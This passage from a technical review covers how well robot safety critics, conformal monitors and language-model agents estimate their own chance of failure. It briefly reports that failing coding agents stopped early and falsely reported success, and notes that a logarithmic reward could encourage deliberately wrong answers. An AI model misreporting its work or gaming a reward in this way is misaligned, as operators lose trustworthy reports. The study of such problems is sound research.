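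Prasad suspects the cause is bootstrapping from a policy that keeps changing, which all three algorithms do. Some theory supports this. Bellemare and colleagues prove that repeated updates bring the predicted distribution ever closer to the true one when the policy is fixed, but that only the average return is sure to settle when the policy changes to follow the highest average. If two routes have the same average return but different risks, the robot can switch between them indefinitely, and the predicted distribution switches too.

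Prasad tried three repairs, with three seeds per game:

- Training the agent to maximize CVaR instead of the average return changed little. He still refuted 88–98% of the largest predictions and confirmed none.
- Averaging the quantiles of five networks reduced the refuted share from 95% to 81% in Breakout, from 100% to 98% in Seaquest and from 95% to 57% in Asterix. It also produced eight confirmed trade-offs, all in Breakout.
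- Recalibration, which fits a curve from predicted to true gaps, worked well on RiskyGrid. On MinAtar the best curve shrank the largest predictions to 12–22% of their size and left no real trade-off standing.

The ensemble helped most, as one would expect if much of the error is independent noise. The recalibration result is harder to interpret, because in games with almost no trade-offs, shrinking every prediction towards zero is the right correction. In another control, Prasad trained the same kind of network directly on the true distributions and it fitted them well, so the network itself isn't the problem.

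### Evidence that learned distributions are accurate or useful

*Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Groom, Darvariu and colleagues, 2026) removes the effect of a changing policy by training several kinds of critic on one frozen policy for a simulated robotics task. It compares the critics' distributions with simulated returns for 1,578 pairs of situation and action. The typical distance from the simulated returns was 12.2 for C51, 16.7 for IQN and 54.2 for an earlier method called Value Flows. In a separate small problem about when to replace a machine, both C51 and IQN found the policy with the best CVaR at 10%.

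This fits Prasad's suspicion about changing policies, but Groom and colleagues measured how well each whole distribution fit, while Prasad measured the gap between two actions where the network predicted the largest gap. Returns at the high-variance Breakout state had a standard deviation of about 2.3, so a false gap of 0.4 would hardly affect the overall fit.

Groom and colleagues favour C51, as does *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021). The 2021 paper compared learned and simulated return distributions on a seven-by-seven grid with a trap and random moves. C51, QR-DQN and IQN all found the best policy, but only C51 learned a distribution with a satisfactory shape. The paper advises against using the quantile methods, QR-DQN and IQN, for risk-aware agents. However, the comparison was made by eye for one state, and C51 did no better than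 the others in Prasad's games, so it would be rash to treat C51 as the safe choice.

The best evidence that learned return distributions are useful comes from agents trained to limit a cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) tested two such methods, WCSAC and OQ-SAC, on four simulated walking and running tasks. It measured actual costs over 100 episodes, and the average cost of the ten worst episodes had to stay within 25. WCSAC met this limit in every training run on two of the tasks. OQ-SAC met it in every run on three tasks and in four of five runs on the fourth.

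An agent can meet such a limit even if its learned cost distribution is badly wrong. WCSAC's critic predicts only the mean and variance of the cost and assumes a normal distribution, so its CVaR at the 10% level is 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. If a fall costs 1,000 and happens on 0.1% of deliveries, with no other costs, a critic with the correct mean and variance overestimates the CVaR for the worst tenth of deliveries, giving 56 instead of 10. For the worst thousandth, it greatly underestimates the CVaR, giving 107 instead of 1,000.

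### From relative risk to failure probability

Prasad's audit is one author's work on small games. He also tested a pretrained QR-DQN agent on full-size Atari games. He refuted all 14 of the largest predictions in Breakout but only 2 of 14 in Seaquest. The agent had trained without the random action repeats he used in the test, so he doesn't count this test as an independent replication.

For failure probabilities, a bigger limitation is that the excess gap compares two actions, so errors they share cancel out. If a network predicts a 0.1% chance of a fall for each action when the true chance is 5% for both, the predicted gap can still be exactly right. An agent might therefore pass the audit while badly underestimating how often it fails.

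The same restarts could be used to test the network directly, by adding up the probability it assigns to returns bad enough to mean a fall and comparing that with the share of continuations that end in a fall. If 2,000 continuations of an action produce no falls, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a fall is 0.15%. Lowering that bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 continuations per action without a fall, fifteen times as many. Prasad's 9.6 million continuations cost less than $9 of computing time, so the larger test would cost under $135 in games of this size.

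## Can a miscalibrated failure estimate be corrected after training?

If a robot falls on 20% of the deliveries for which its critic outputs 10%, an engineer may be able to fix the estimate by replacing every 10% with 20%, without retraining the critic. This is called *post-hoc recalibration*. The engineer fits a function that turns the critic's output into a better probability, using a *held-out set* of cases not used in training.

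### Fitting the correction

*Temperature scaling* has a single adjustable number, T. It converts the output p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), divides by T and converts the result back to a probability. A T above 1 moves every output towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves it away. The engineer picks the T with the best logarithmic score on the held-out set.

*Histogram binning* sorts the cases into bins by output and replaces each output with the observed frequency of failure in its bin. *Isotonic regression* also uses observed frequencies but never assigns a lower probability to a higher output. If the frequencies of two neighbouring groups would break this rule, it merges the groups and uses their combined frequency.

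Suppose the held-out set contains 1,000 deliveries at each of three outputs.

| Critic's output | Falls in 1,000 deliveries | Temperature scaling (T = 1.62) | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 210 | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| 20% | 190 | 30% | 19% | 20% |
| 80% | 600 | 70% | 60% | 60% |

Temperature scaling lowers the ECE only from 0.11 to 0.07, because no single T suits all three groups, and it worsens calibration for the middle group. Histogram binning matches the held-out set exactly but now rates the first group as more dangerous than the second. Chance could easily produce a difference of 20 falls, so merging the two groups is probably wiser. The engineer fitted the correction to these same deliveries, so the exact match is not evidence that it works, and testing it requires new deliveries.

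Temperature scaling and histogram binning can both give wrong estimates when failures are rare. Suppose a critic understates every risk tenfold, giving 1 in 1,000 for a true risk of 1 in 100, and 1 in a million for a true risk of 1 in 100,000. Temperature scaling with T = 1.5 corrects the first estimate but raises the second to about 1 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. Logistic calibration, which also adds a constant to the log-odds, corrects both. With histogram binning, if the true risk in a bin is 1 in 10,000 and the bin holds 1,000 deliveries, there is a 90% chance that none of them ended in a fall, which would make the corrected estimate zero.

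### Calibrating against the next step

These methods need to know how each case ended. Developers often have only recordings of single steps, perhaps from a different policy. For that situation van der Laan and Kallus replace the outcome with the one-step target from the Bellman equation. A value estimate v is *Bellman calibrated* if

v(S) = E[R + γ v(S′) | v(S)],

where R is the reward, or for a safety critic the failure signal, and S′ is the next situation. Among all situations with the same output, the average target has to equal that output. The ordinary Bellman equation demands this in every situation separately, which is much harder to achieve or even to check.

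The weaker condition lets errors cancel. In the earlier example of equally common wet and dry stairs, with true risks of 18% and 2%, a critic that gives both 10% meets the condition if the delivery ends on the next step. If a corridor always leads to the wet staircase and γ = 0.99, the critic gives the corridor 9.9%. This exactly matches its target, so it also meets the condition, but a perfect critic would give 17.8%.

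A Bellman-calibrated critic can still be badly calibrated in the ordinary sense, because its targets include the errors in its own next-step estimates. An engineer who has complete runs of the current policy should calibrate the critic against how those runs ended.

The algorithm, *iterated Bellman calibration*, works as follows:

1. Take the trained estimate v and a set of recorded steps that it was not trained on.
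2. For each step, compute the target: the reward plus γ times the current corrected value of the next situation.
3. If the steps come from another policy, adjust the targets. The adjustment combines a model's prediction of the target with weights for how much more often the policy of interest would choose the recorded action. It is right on average if either the model or the weights are right.
4. Fit a function from the original output v(S) to these targets, using histogram binning or isotonic regression.
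5. Apply that function to the next situations and return to step 2.

The correction has to be repeated because changing the estimates also changes their targets. The remaining error is multiplied by about γ each round, so with γ = 0.99 a hundredfold reduction takes about 460 rounds. Each round takes little compute because it only fits a curve in one variable. With isotonic regression, the groups can change between rounds, and part of the theory then no longer holds. Van der Laan and Kallus therefore recommend finding the groups once and then only averaging within them.

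### Information that the score has lost

Their main theorem bounds how far the estimate is from the true value:

error of v ≤ (√C / (1 − γ)) × (calibration error + refinement error).

All three errors are root-mean-square averages over situations. The refinement error is the smallest error that any function of v's output could achieve. C equals 1 if following the policy leaves the mix of situations in the data unchanged, and it grows if the policy leads to situations that are rare in the data.

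Recalibration can reduce the calibration error but not the refinement error, because two situations with the same output always get the same corrected output. If the critic gives both the wet staircase and the dry one 10%, no correction to that number can separate them. A strictly increasing correction such as temperature scaling leaves AUROC unchanged, and isotonic regression changes the ranking only by adding ties. Histogram binning can reorder whole groups of situations, which helps if the critic ranked the groups wrongly, but it can't separate situations within a group.

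The theorem is of little use for tiny probabilities. With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the calibration error is multiplied by 100, so a calibration error of 0.001 still allows an error of 0.1 in the value. For isotonic regression, the bound on the calibration error falls only with the cube root of the number of recorded steps. Even if the unknown constant in that bound were 1, getting below 1 in 10,000 would take about a trillion steps. These are worst-case bounds, and actual errors may be much smaller, but the bounds can't certify a small failure probability.

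Van der Laan and Kallus also tested the method on recordings of a simulated hopping robot, with 11 policies and 20 random splits of the data. Calibration error fell to 77–79% of its original value, depending on how they estimated it. The mean squared difference between the estimates and their one-step targets barely changed, at 1.002 times the original, as expected if most of the error came from missing information. The values in this test were rewards, so the results are not direct evidence about failures.

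### Robot tests with plenty of failures

Mao and colleagues recalibrated their camera-based safety predictors for a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and a small physical car that had to stay in its lane. For each predictor they tried seven corrections, including the three above, and kept the one with the lowest ECE. The table shows ECE before and after correction for a network that estimates safety directly from images.

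| System and frames ahead | Shortest | Middle | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car (60, 120, 180) | 0.072 → 0.008 | 0.135 → 0.009 | 0.139 → 0.009 |
| Cart pole (10, 20, 30) | 0.135 → 0.003 | 0.403 → 0.003 | 0.739 → 0.006 |
| Physical car (30, 60, 90) | 0.066 → 0.029 | 0.181 → 0.061 | 0.280 → 0.075 |

The cart-pole figures before correction are doubtful. ECE cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score on the same predictions, yet at 30 frames Mao and colleagues report an ECE of 0.739 and a Brier score of 0.190, whose square root is about 0.44. The racing-car results don't have this problem, and they show a large improvement. The correction worked less well on the physical car. Another predictor from Mao and colleagues improved only from 0.210 to 0.197 at 60 frames.

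Mao and colleagues favoured simulators partly because real-world data rarely contain enough safety violations, and they resampled the training data so that half of the cases were unsafe. This resampling may have caused some of the miscalibration they removed.

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, trained a network to predict whether a simulated robot's planned movements would cause a collision. In a single run, temperature scaling alone lowered the ECE from 0.072 to 0.052. Their full method, which combines temperature scaling with a training penalty for miscalibration, had an ECE of 0.04, compared with 0.14 for a separately trained model without the penalty. The two models discriminated almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87. This second comparison is weaker evidence about correction after training, because the models were also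 trained differently.

About 12% of the cases were collisions, because Zhong and colleagues collected failures from a deliberately undertrained policy. Always predicting this base rate would give a Brier score of 0.106, compared with 0.08 for the full method. An average error of 0.04 is a third of the base rate in this dataset, but it would be 400 times the base rate for a robot that falls once in 10,000 deliveries.

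### Thresholds with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* is a way to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, whatever the quality of the score. Suppose a monitor gives each run a danger score, and an engineer has the scores of N successful runs. If the next successful run comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. The engineer therefore sets the alarm at the kth smallest score, with

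k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The next successful run then exceeds the threshold with probability at most ε. With 99 runs and ε = 5%, k is 95.

If k is larger than N, no recorded score is high enough to be a safe threshold, so the threshold must be infinite and the alarm never sounds. Avoiding this requires at least 1/ε − 1 runs, which is 19 for a level of 5% and 9,999 for a level of 1 in 10,000.

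The conformal guarantee needs only 9,999 runs, fewer than the 30,000 clean runs that the 3/n rule requires, because it is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have collected. With 9,999 runs, the threshold is the highest score among them, and there is a 37% chance that the true rate of exceeding it is above 1 in 10,000. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the rate for their own threshold is no higher than 1 in 10,000 still needs about 30,000 runs.

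A threshold set on successful runs limits false alarms but not missed failures, since a monitor that never sounds has no false alarms. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, set their thresholds from 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, and note that a guarantee about failures would require failure data. With the two kinds of threshold that their proof covers, the monitor caught 72% and 59% of failures. With a third kind, which the proof doesn't cover, it caught 91% but gave false alarms on 35% of successful runs.

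To limit missed failures, the engineer has to set the threshold from past failures. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does this for a driver warning system and for a robot that picks up objects. The miss rates stayed within the limit, and in many setups fewer than 1% of safe situations triggered a warning. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), people watched a robot and stopped it when it became unsafe. The monitor warns when the robot comes too close to a state where someone stopped an earlier run. It is meant to work with as few as 25 unsafe runs, and with 25 the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%.

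A monitor that misses 5% of falls can still be useful when falls are rare. If a robot falls on 1 delivery in 10,000, only 1 delivery in 200,000 ends in a fall without a warning. Collecting the 19 falls needed to set this threshold takes about 190,000 deliveries. Lowering the miss rate to 1 in 10,000 would take 9,999 falls, or about 100 million deliveries.

But a warning doesn't give the probability of failure. If this monitor also sounds on 1% of safe deliveries, in a million deliveries it sounds before 95 falls and about 10,000 safe arrivals, so the chance of a fall after a warning is less than 1%. Luo and colleagues add that misses may come in clusters. Clustering hardly matters to one driver, who will rarely face two collisions, but it should worry a company with a large fleet.

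Mao and colleagues apply the same idea to calibration error. They divide held-out predictions into bins, draw many random samples from each bin, and record the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each sample. They use the conformal threshold on these gaps as the bin's error bound. At the 95% level, the bounds averaged 0.092 for the racing car, 0.041 for the cart pole and 0.063 for the physical car, and contained the gaps in test data 96–99% of the time.

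With a bound of 0.092, an estimated 5% risk could be anything from zero to 14%. The bounds also don't account for failures that are absent from the bin. If 1,000 cases with a predicted risk near zero include no failures, every random sample has a gap near zero, so the bound is near zero too, even though the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%.

### Correcting a learned safe set

A reachability method gives each state a safety margin, and the states with positive margins form the safe set. If a neural network learned the margins, some states in that set may be dangerous. Calibration here means finding what share of the set is dangerous and adjusting the set until that share is acceptable.

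Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, draw N random states from the set, simulate the robot from each, and count the k runs that fail. With confidence 1 − β, the dangerous share is at most ε if

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the chance of k or fewer failures if the dangerous share were exactly ε. With k = 0 and β = 5%, this is the 3/n rule again, and they prove that the standard form of conformal prediction reduces to the same calculation.

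Tolerating a few failures in the sample lets an engineer keep a much larger set. For three simulated cars that had to avoid each other, Lin and Bansal increased the verified volume from 0.56 to 0.81 by accepting 99.974% safety instead of 99.999%. This raised the bound on the dangerous share of the set 26-fold, from 0.001% to 0.026%, and whether the larger set justifies the added risk depends on the use. The bound applies to the share of states that are dangerous, so a robot that often starts in those states will fail far more often than 0.026% of the time.

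*Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of simulations needed by choosing where to sample. The method repeatedly picks the state where it estimates the largest error, usually near the edge of the set, simulates from there and refits the set. A separate random sample and a conformal adjustment keep the error estimates from being too low. In a simulated drone race, the bounds on the share of misclassified states were between 1.2% and 2.2%. Lin and Bansal's approach gave bounds from 0.3% to 20%, depending on the settings, and its tightest bounds required the most samples.

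These bounds barely reflected how hard the problem was. In a region rarely visited during the original training, every method produced a less accurate set, but the new method's bound stayed at about 2%. With four variables free to change instead of two, the bound fell to 1.2%, but Deglurkar and colleagues had also lowered the confidence level of the conformal step from 95% to 85%, so the smaller bound came with a weaker guarantee.

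### When conditions change

All of these corrections assume that future cases resemble the held-out ones. If an engineer raised the estimated chance of a fall from 10% to 20% based on last winter's falls, the corrected estimate will be wrong once someone carpets the stairs.

Römer and colleagues built a monitor that gave more false alarms than intended when they deliberately altered some of the test scenes, for example by changing the size of the blocks that the robot had to stack. They set its thresholds for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%. On average across these settings, the two thresholds covered by the proof triggered alarms on 16% and 13% of successful runs. This doesn't contradict the proof, which applies only to unaltered scenes.

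Missed dangers can increase much more. An image classifier that Mao and colleagues trained for the racing car labelled 0.4% of unsafe images as safe under normal conditions, but 53% when the images were predicted ones that differed strongly from its training data. They then adjusted the network during use to make its answers more confident and more consistent across several altered copies of each image. This cut the rate to 7% for the racing car, but only from 22% to 17% for the cart pole. They measured only wrong labels in this test, so it doesn't show whether calibration improved, and making a network more confident could easily make its probabilities worse.

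Another remedy is to include altered conditions in the calibration data. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) did this for robots that follow written instructions, adding runs with distracting objects and reworded commands to both the training and calibration data. On a physical robot, the average F1 score over nine threshold settings rose from 0.41 to 0.54 with one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 with another. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

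A detector that sounded the alarm on every run would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, so the improved detector still did worse than a constant alarm with the first policy. Those scores also imply that roughly 60% of the test runs failed, so failures in this test were far more common than rare disasters. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the extra runs don't restore the formal guarantee, and that detection may still get worse under changes the runs don't cover.

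Using a corrected estimate can change which actions a robot takes, and the correction may not hold for the new actions. If the robot only ranks its options and the correction preserves their order, it makes the same choices as before, so a correction fitted to those choices stays valid. But if the robot rejects any action with an estimated failure probability above 15%, and the correction raises 10% to 20%, it now rejects actions that it used to take, and the actions it takes instead have their own failure rate. The engineer then needs a new held-out set, collected while the robot uses the corrected critic.

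## Can a language model tell how likely it is to fail at a task?

An operator can get a failure probability from a language model by asking for one, without training a critic. The number in the model's answer is called its verbalized confidence. Researchers usually ask for the chance of success, so the failure probability is 100% minus that number.

### Stated numbers and token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each one, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. For example, if someone asks for the capital of Australia, the model might give "Canberra" a token probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.2. If the person then asks how sure the model is, it may write "95%". This verbalized confidence doesn't have to match the token probability.

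*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) cites a review that found verbalized confidence less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. But token probabilities can also be too high. A model that reasons at length has usually settled on an answer before it writes the final one, so the tokens of that answer get a high probability even when they are wrong. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36 for these token probabilities on a set of factual questions.

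In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced the idea of a model predicting its own success and showed that language models can often identify which questions they will answer correctly. Predicting success is harder for an *agent*, a language model that carries out a task by editing files, running commands and reading the results. No single token represents the success of the whole task, and high confidence in each step doesn't justify high confidence in the whole. An agent that must get all 50 steps of a task right, with an independent 99% chance at each, succeeds only 61% of the time.

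### Asking before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that typically require changes to several files. They used tests to check whether each *patch*, the agent's proposed change to the code, solved the problem. In separate runs, the same model estimated how likely the work was to succeed. Before the work began, it could read the code but not run or change it. During the work, it saw the record so far, and afterwards it reviewed the finished patch.

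In the table, the last estimate comes from a reviewer with different instructions, and the AUROC column follows the order of the three estimates.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after searching for bugs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62, 0.58, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.57 |
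| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64, 0.55, 0.64 |

After doing the work, the models estimated their chance of failure at 27%, 23% and 39%, when the true rates were 65%, 78% and 73%. Always predicting each model's true failure rate would have given Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. The models' best scores with any of these prompts were worse, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

Seeing the finished patch didn't help the models tell good work from bad. For all three, AUROC was slightly higher for estimates made before the work than for those made in the ordinary review afterwards. With so few successes, these differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the estimated chance of success before the work was 45%, because the agent would have to know the exact name of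 a setting in another program. After reading a tidy patch, the reviewer gave an estimate of 82%, but the patch failed.

Estimates fell as the work went on. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its true success rate, and then rose to 61% at the review of the finished patch. The drop did little to predict failure, because estimates fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Claude's fell slightly more in the successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38. An operator who stopped every run with a falling estimate would therefore have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones.

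Asking several models doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed beforehand on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

### Telling the reviewer to find bugs

Under the ordinary review prompt, the reviewer estimates how likely the patch is to be correct. Under the adversarial prompt, the reviewer's job is to find problems, such as unusual inputs or missing pieces, and it gives a probability only after that search. On a task in OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue, the patch also failed. The ordinary reviewer had judged the one-line change sensible and given it an 85% chance of being correct. The adversarial reviewer followed the data further, found that later code would drop the new field, and gave 25%.

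Across all tasks, the adversarial prompt lowered expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But when most patches fail, any prompt that lowers the estimates will improve calibration. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for patches that worked and patches that failed. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 points on failing ones, so searching for bugs lowered its estimates without making it much better at telling the two apart. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further on failing patches (18 points against 5, and 16 against 8), which suggests that they found real bugs, but neither difference was statistically significant.

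Shifting all the estimates up or down doesn't require a second review. When Kaddour and colleagues applied logistic calibration to GPT's ordinary estimates, ECE fell to 0.01. AUROC stayed at 0.58, so the corrected estimates are probably close to the 35% base rate for almost every task and of little use for deciding which patches to check. They don't say whether they fitted the correction on separate tasks, so the 0.01 may be too favourable.

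### Experience and newer models

A model might judge its chances more realistically after seeing itself fail. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this by offering models nine programming contracts in sequence. Each model could see the record of its earlier contracts. A success earned $1, a failure cost $1, and the model could decline any contract. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract earned nothing on average.

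Every model kept predicting a success rate above 50%, though some became less overconfident. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted about half of the contracts by the fifth offer and made a profit. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. The models' choices were approximately rational given their own estimates, so they lost money mainly because those estimates were too high. Sonnet profited mostly by accepting fewer contracts, since its ability to predict which ones it could complete didn't improve.

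In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked agents for a new estimate after every action on 499 software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, the opposite of what Kaddour and colleagues saw. The two studies used different models, tasks and questions. Kaddour and colleagues told the model to look for signs of confusion in the record, which may have made it less confident.

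Models from 2026 are far more capable, but several studies still find them overconfident. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Removing those that were already settled or badly posed left 87. The model's average forecast was 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. Its ECE was 0.51.

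Part of this gap probably comes from selection, as with a robot's chosen actions, because the model picked problems to which it gave high estimates. The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked language models to forecast their own success on two sets of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. GLM-5.2, a large model with downloadable weights, overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points. On the easier set, it predicted a failure rate of about 14% but failed 27% of the time. Two small models overestimated their success rates by 22 to 41 points. For one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B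 failed all 32.

Even the best agents fail most of the time on longer projects. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine models chains of 5 to 15 programming requests, each building on the agent's earlier code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed the whole chain in 18.5% of its attempts. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking the work only against their own expectations, so an operator who treated such a report as a forecast would be badly misled.

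### Rewarding honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning may encourage overconfidence. It typically gives a language model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and stating doubt earns nothing. Damani and colleagues add a Brier penalty in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards):

reward = y − (q − y)²,

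where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (p − q)² = p² − (p − q)².

The best confidence is therefore q = p, which gives a reward of p². This reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The model can't gain by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, because that earns zero.

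If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier penalty in this reward, a model could get a higher reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. That answer would get a reward of zero. If the model instead gave its best answer, with probability p of being correct, and stated its confidence honestly, its average reward would be p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is −0.19 when p is 50%, and it is negative whenever p is below about 65%. The logarithmic score is better for testing forecasts of rare failures, but using it in this reward can encourage deliberately wrong answers.

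Errors in tiny probabilities barely change the Brier penalty, so training with it will hardly correct a model that fails once in 10,000 tasks but estimates its probability of failure as zero.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. With ordinary rewards, it answered 63% correctly and had an ECE of 0.37, the same as if it had always stated 100%. With RLCR, ECE was 0.03 and accuracy was almost unchanged, at 62%. On six other sets of questions, which the model had not been trained on, ECE was 0.46 with ordinary rewards and 0.21 with RLCR, which is still a large error. All of these tests involved single answers.

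### Training agents on how the task ended

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) extends the method to agents. At every step, the agent states the probability that the whole attempt will succeed. When the attempt ends, the agent receives a reward of 1 − (c − Y)² for each stated probability c, where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent is another model with 7 billion parameters, and it was trained by attempting tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores.

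ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 in four versions of the training. Much of this improvement came from learning the base rate. The agent's average stated confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 6% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always stated 6% would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054, compared with Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054 for the trained agents.

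An extra term in the reward probably explains some of the remaining error. To keep the agent from always stating 0% or 100%, one version adds 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which is largest at c = 50%. The total is then no longer a proper score. For a true success probability p, the best answer is

c = (p + 0.2) / 1.4,

which is 14% for a hopeless task and 86% for a certain one. The two versions with this term had an ECE of about 0.11, and the two that rewarded a different kind of spread had about 0.05. An agent that learned the first reward perfectly would never state a failure probability below 14%, however safe the task.

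### What a step counter can predict

Hathidara also trained agents on recorded attempts in ALFWorld, TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The AUROC of the agents' stated confidence rose from between 0.46 and 0.58 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, 0.72 in TextWorld and 0.85 in WebShop. Before training, a measure based on token probabilities ranked steps better than stated confidence did in all three environments, but after training it ranked them worse.

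However, a simple formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained confidence in ALFWorld and TextWorld. When the agent trained by acting in ALFWorld, the step number alone had an AUROC of at least 0.83, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 for stated confidence.

The number of steps taken can seem to predict failure well, because successful attempts end early while failing ones tend to run longer. Suppose two attempts in ten succeed after 10 steps each, and the other eight run for 40 steps before they fail. Then only 20 of the 340 steps, or 6%, belong to successes, and every step after the tenth belongs to a failure. Rating early steps as more likely to succeed than late ones gives an AUROC of 0.875. That score would look impressive, but a warning would save the most work at the first step, when the step number is the same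 for every attempt and can't distinguish successes from failures.

Hathidara therefore looked separately at the first three steps, where the step number does not predict success. On these steps, training by acting in ALFWorld raised AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. After training, 56–66% of the early steps in the top 10% by stated confidence came from successful attempts, up from 49% before training. Among all early steps, the share was 20%.

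Most of this improvement came from recognizing which tasks were hard. To remove the effect of task difficulty, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. In the first three steps of an attempt, AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no reliable improvement. Only 15 to 20 tasks had both outcomes, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed. In TextWorld, training produced a measurable early gain in paired comparisons, but AUROC within a task was still only 0.51, about the same as guessing.

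This is partly because all attempts at a task start from the same situation, so the events that make some succeed and others fail may not have happened yet. The training also favours learning which tasks are likely to fail over learning which attempts are. When all attempts at a task fail, the reward pushes confidence down at every step and doesn't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Such an agent could help an operator decide which tasks to hand over, but it would be much less help in deciding when to interrupt an attempt that is going wrong.

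### Nothing between 0% and 1%

Most prompts ask for the probability of failure as a whole number from 0 to 100. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks then has to answer either 0%, which rules failure out, or 1%, which is a hundred times too high, even if it has accurate information about its failure rate.

In practice, the scale is even coarser. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked the model Qwen3-32B to classify film reviews as positive or negative and to state its confidence. It used only eight different confidence values across the whole dataset, and it stated exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews. The highest value was 98%, so it never stated a chance of error below 2%.

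A user who wants reliable answers has few confidence thresholds to choose from. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. To reach 98% accuracy, the user had to move to the next available threshold and reject 39.7% of the answers.

Merdjanovska and colleagues recover a finer scale from token probabilities. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits, so they average over them:

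confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit is d) + Σ d × P(units digit is d).

If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.9 and 8 with probability 0.1, the confidence is 88 + 5.3 = 93.3%. The method requires no extra run of the model, but it requires token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

On four datasets, this gave between 630 and 2,227 different values, compared with at most 12 for the stated numbers. The finer scale let the user choose a threshold that reached 98% accuracy on film reviews by rejecting 28.1% of the answers. AUROC rose slightly, from 0.661 to 0.670, but calibration hardly improved, with ECE falling from 0.235 to 0.234.

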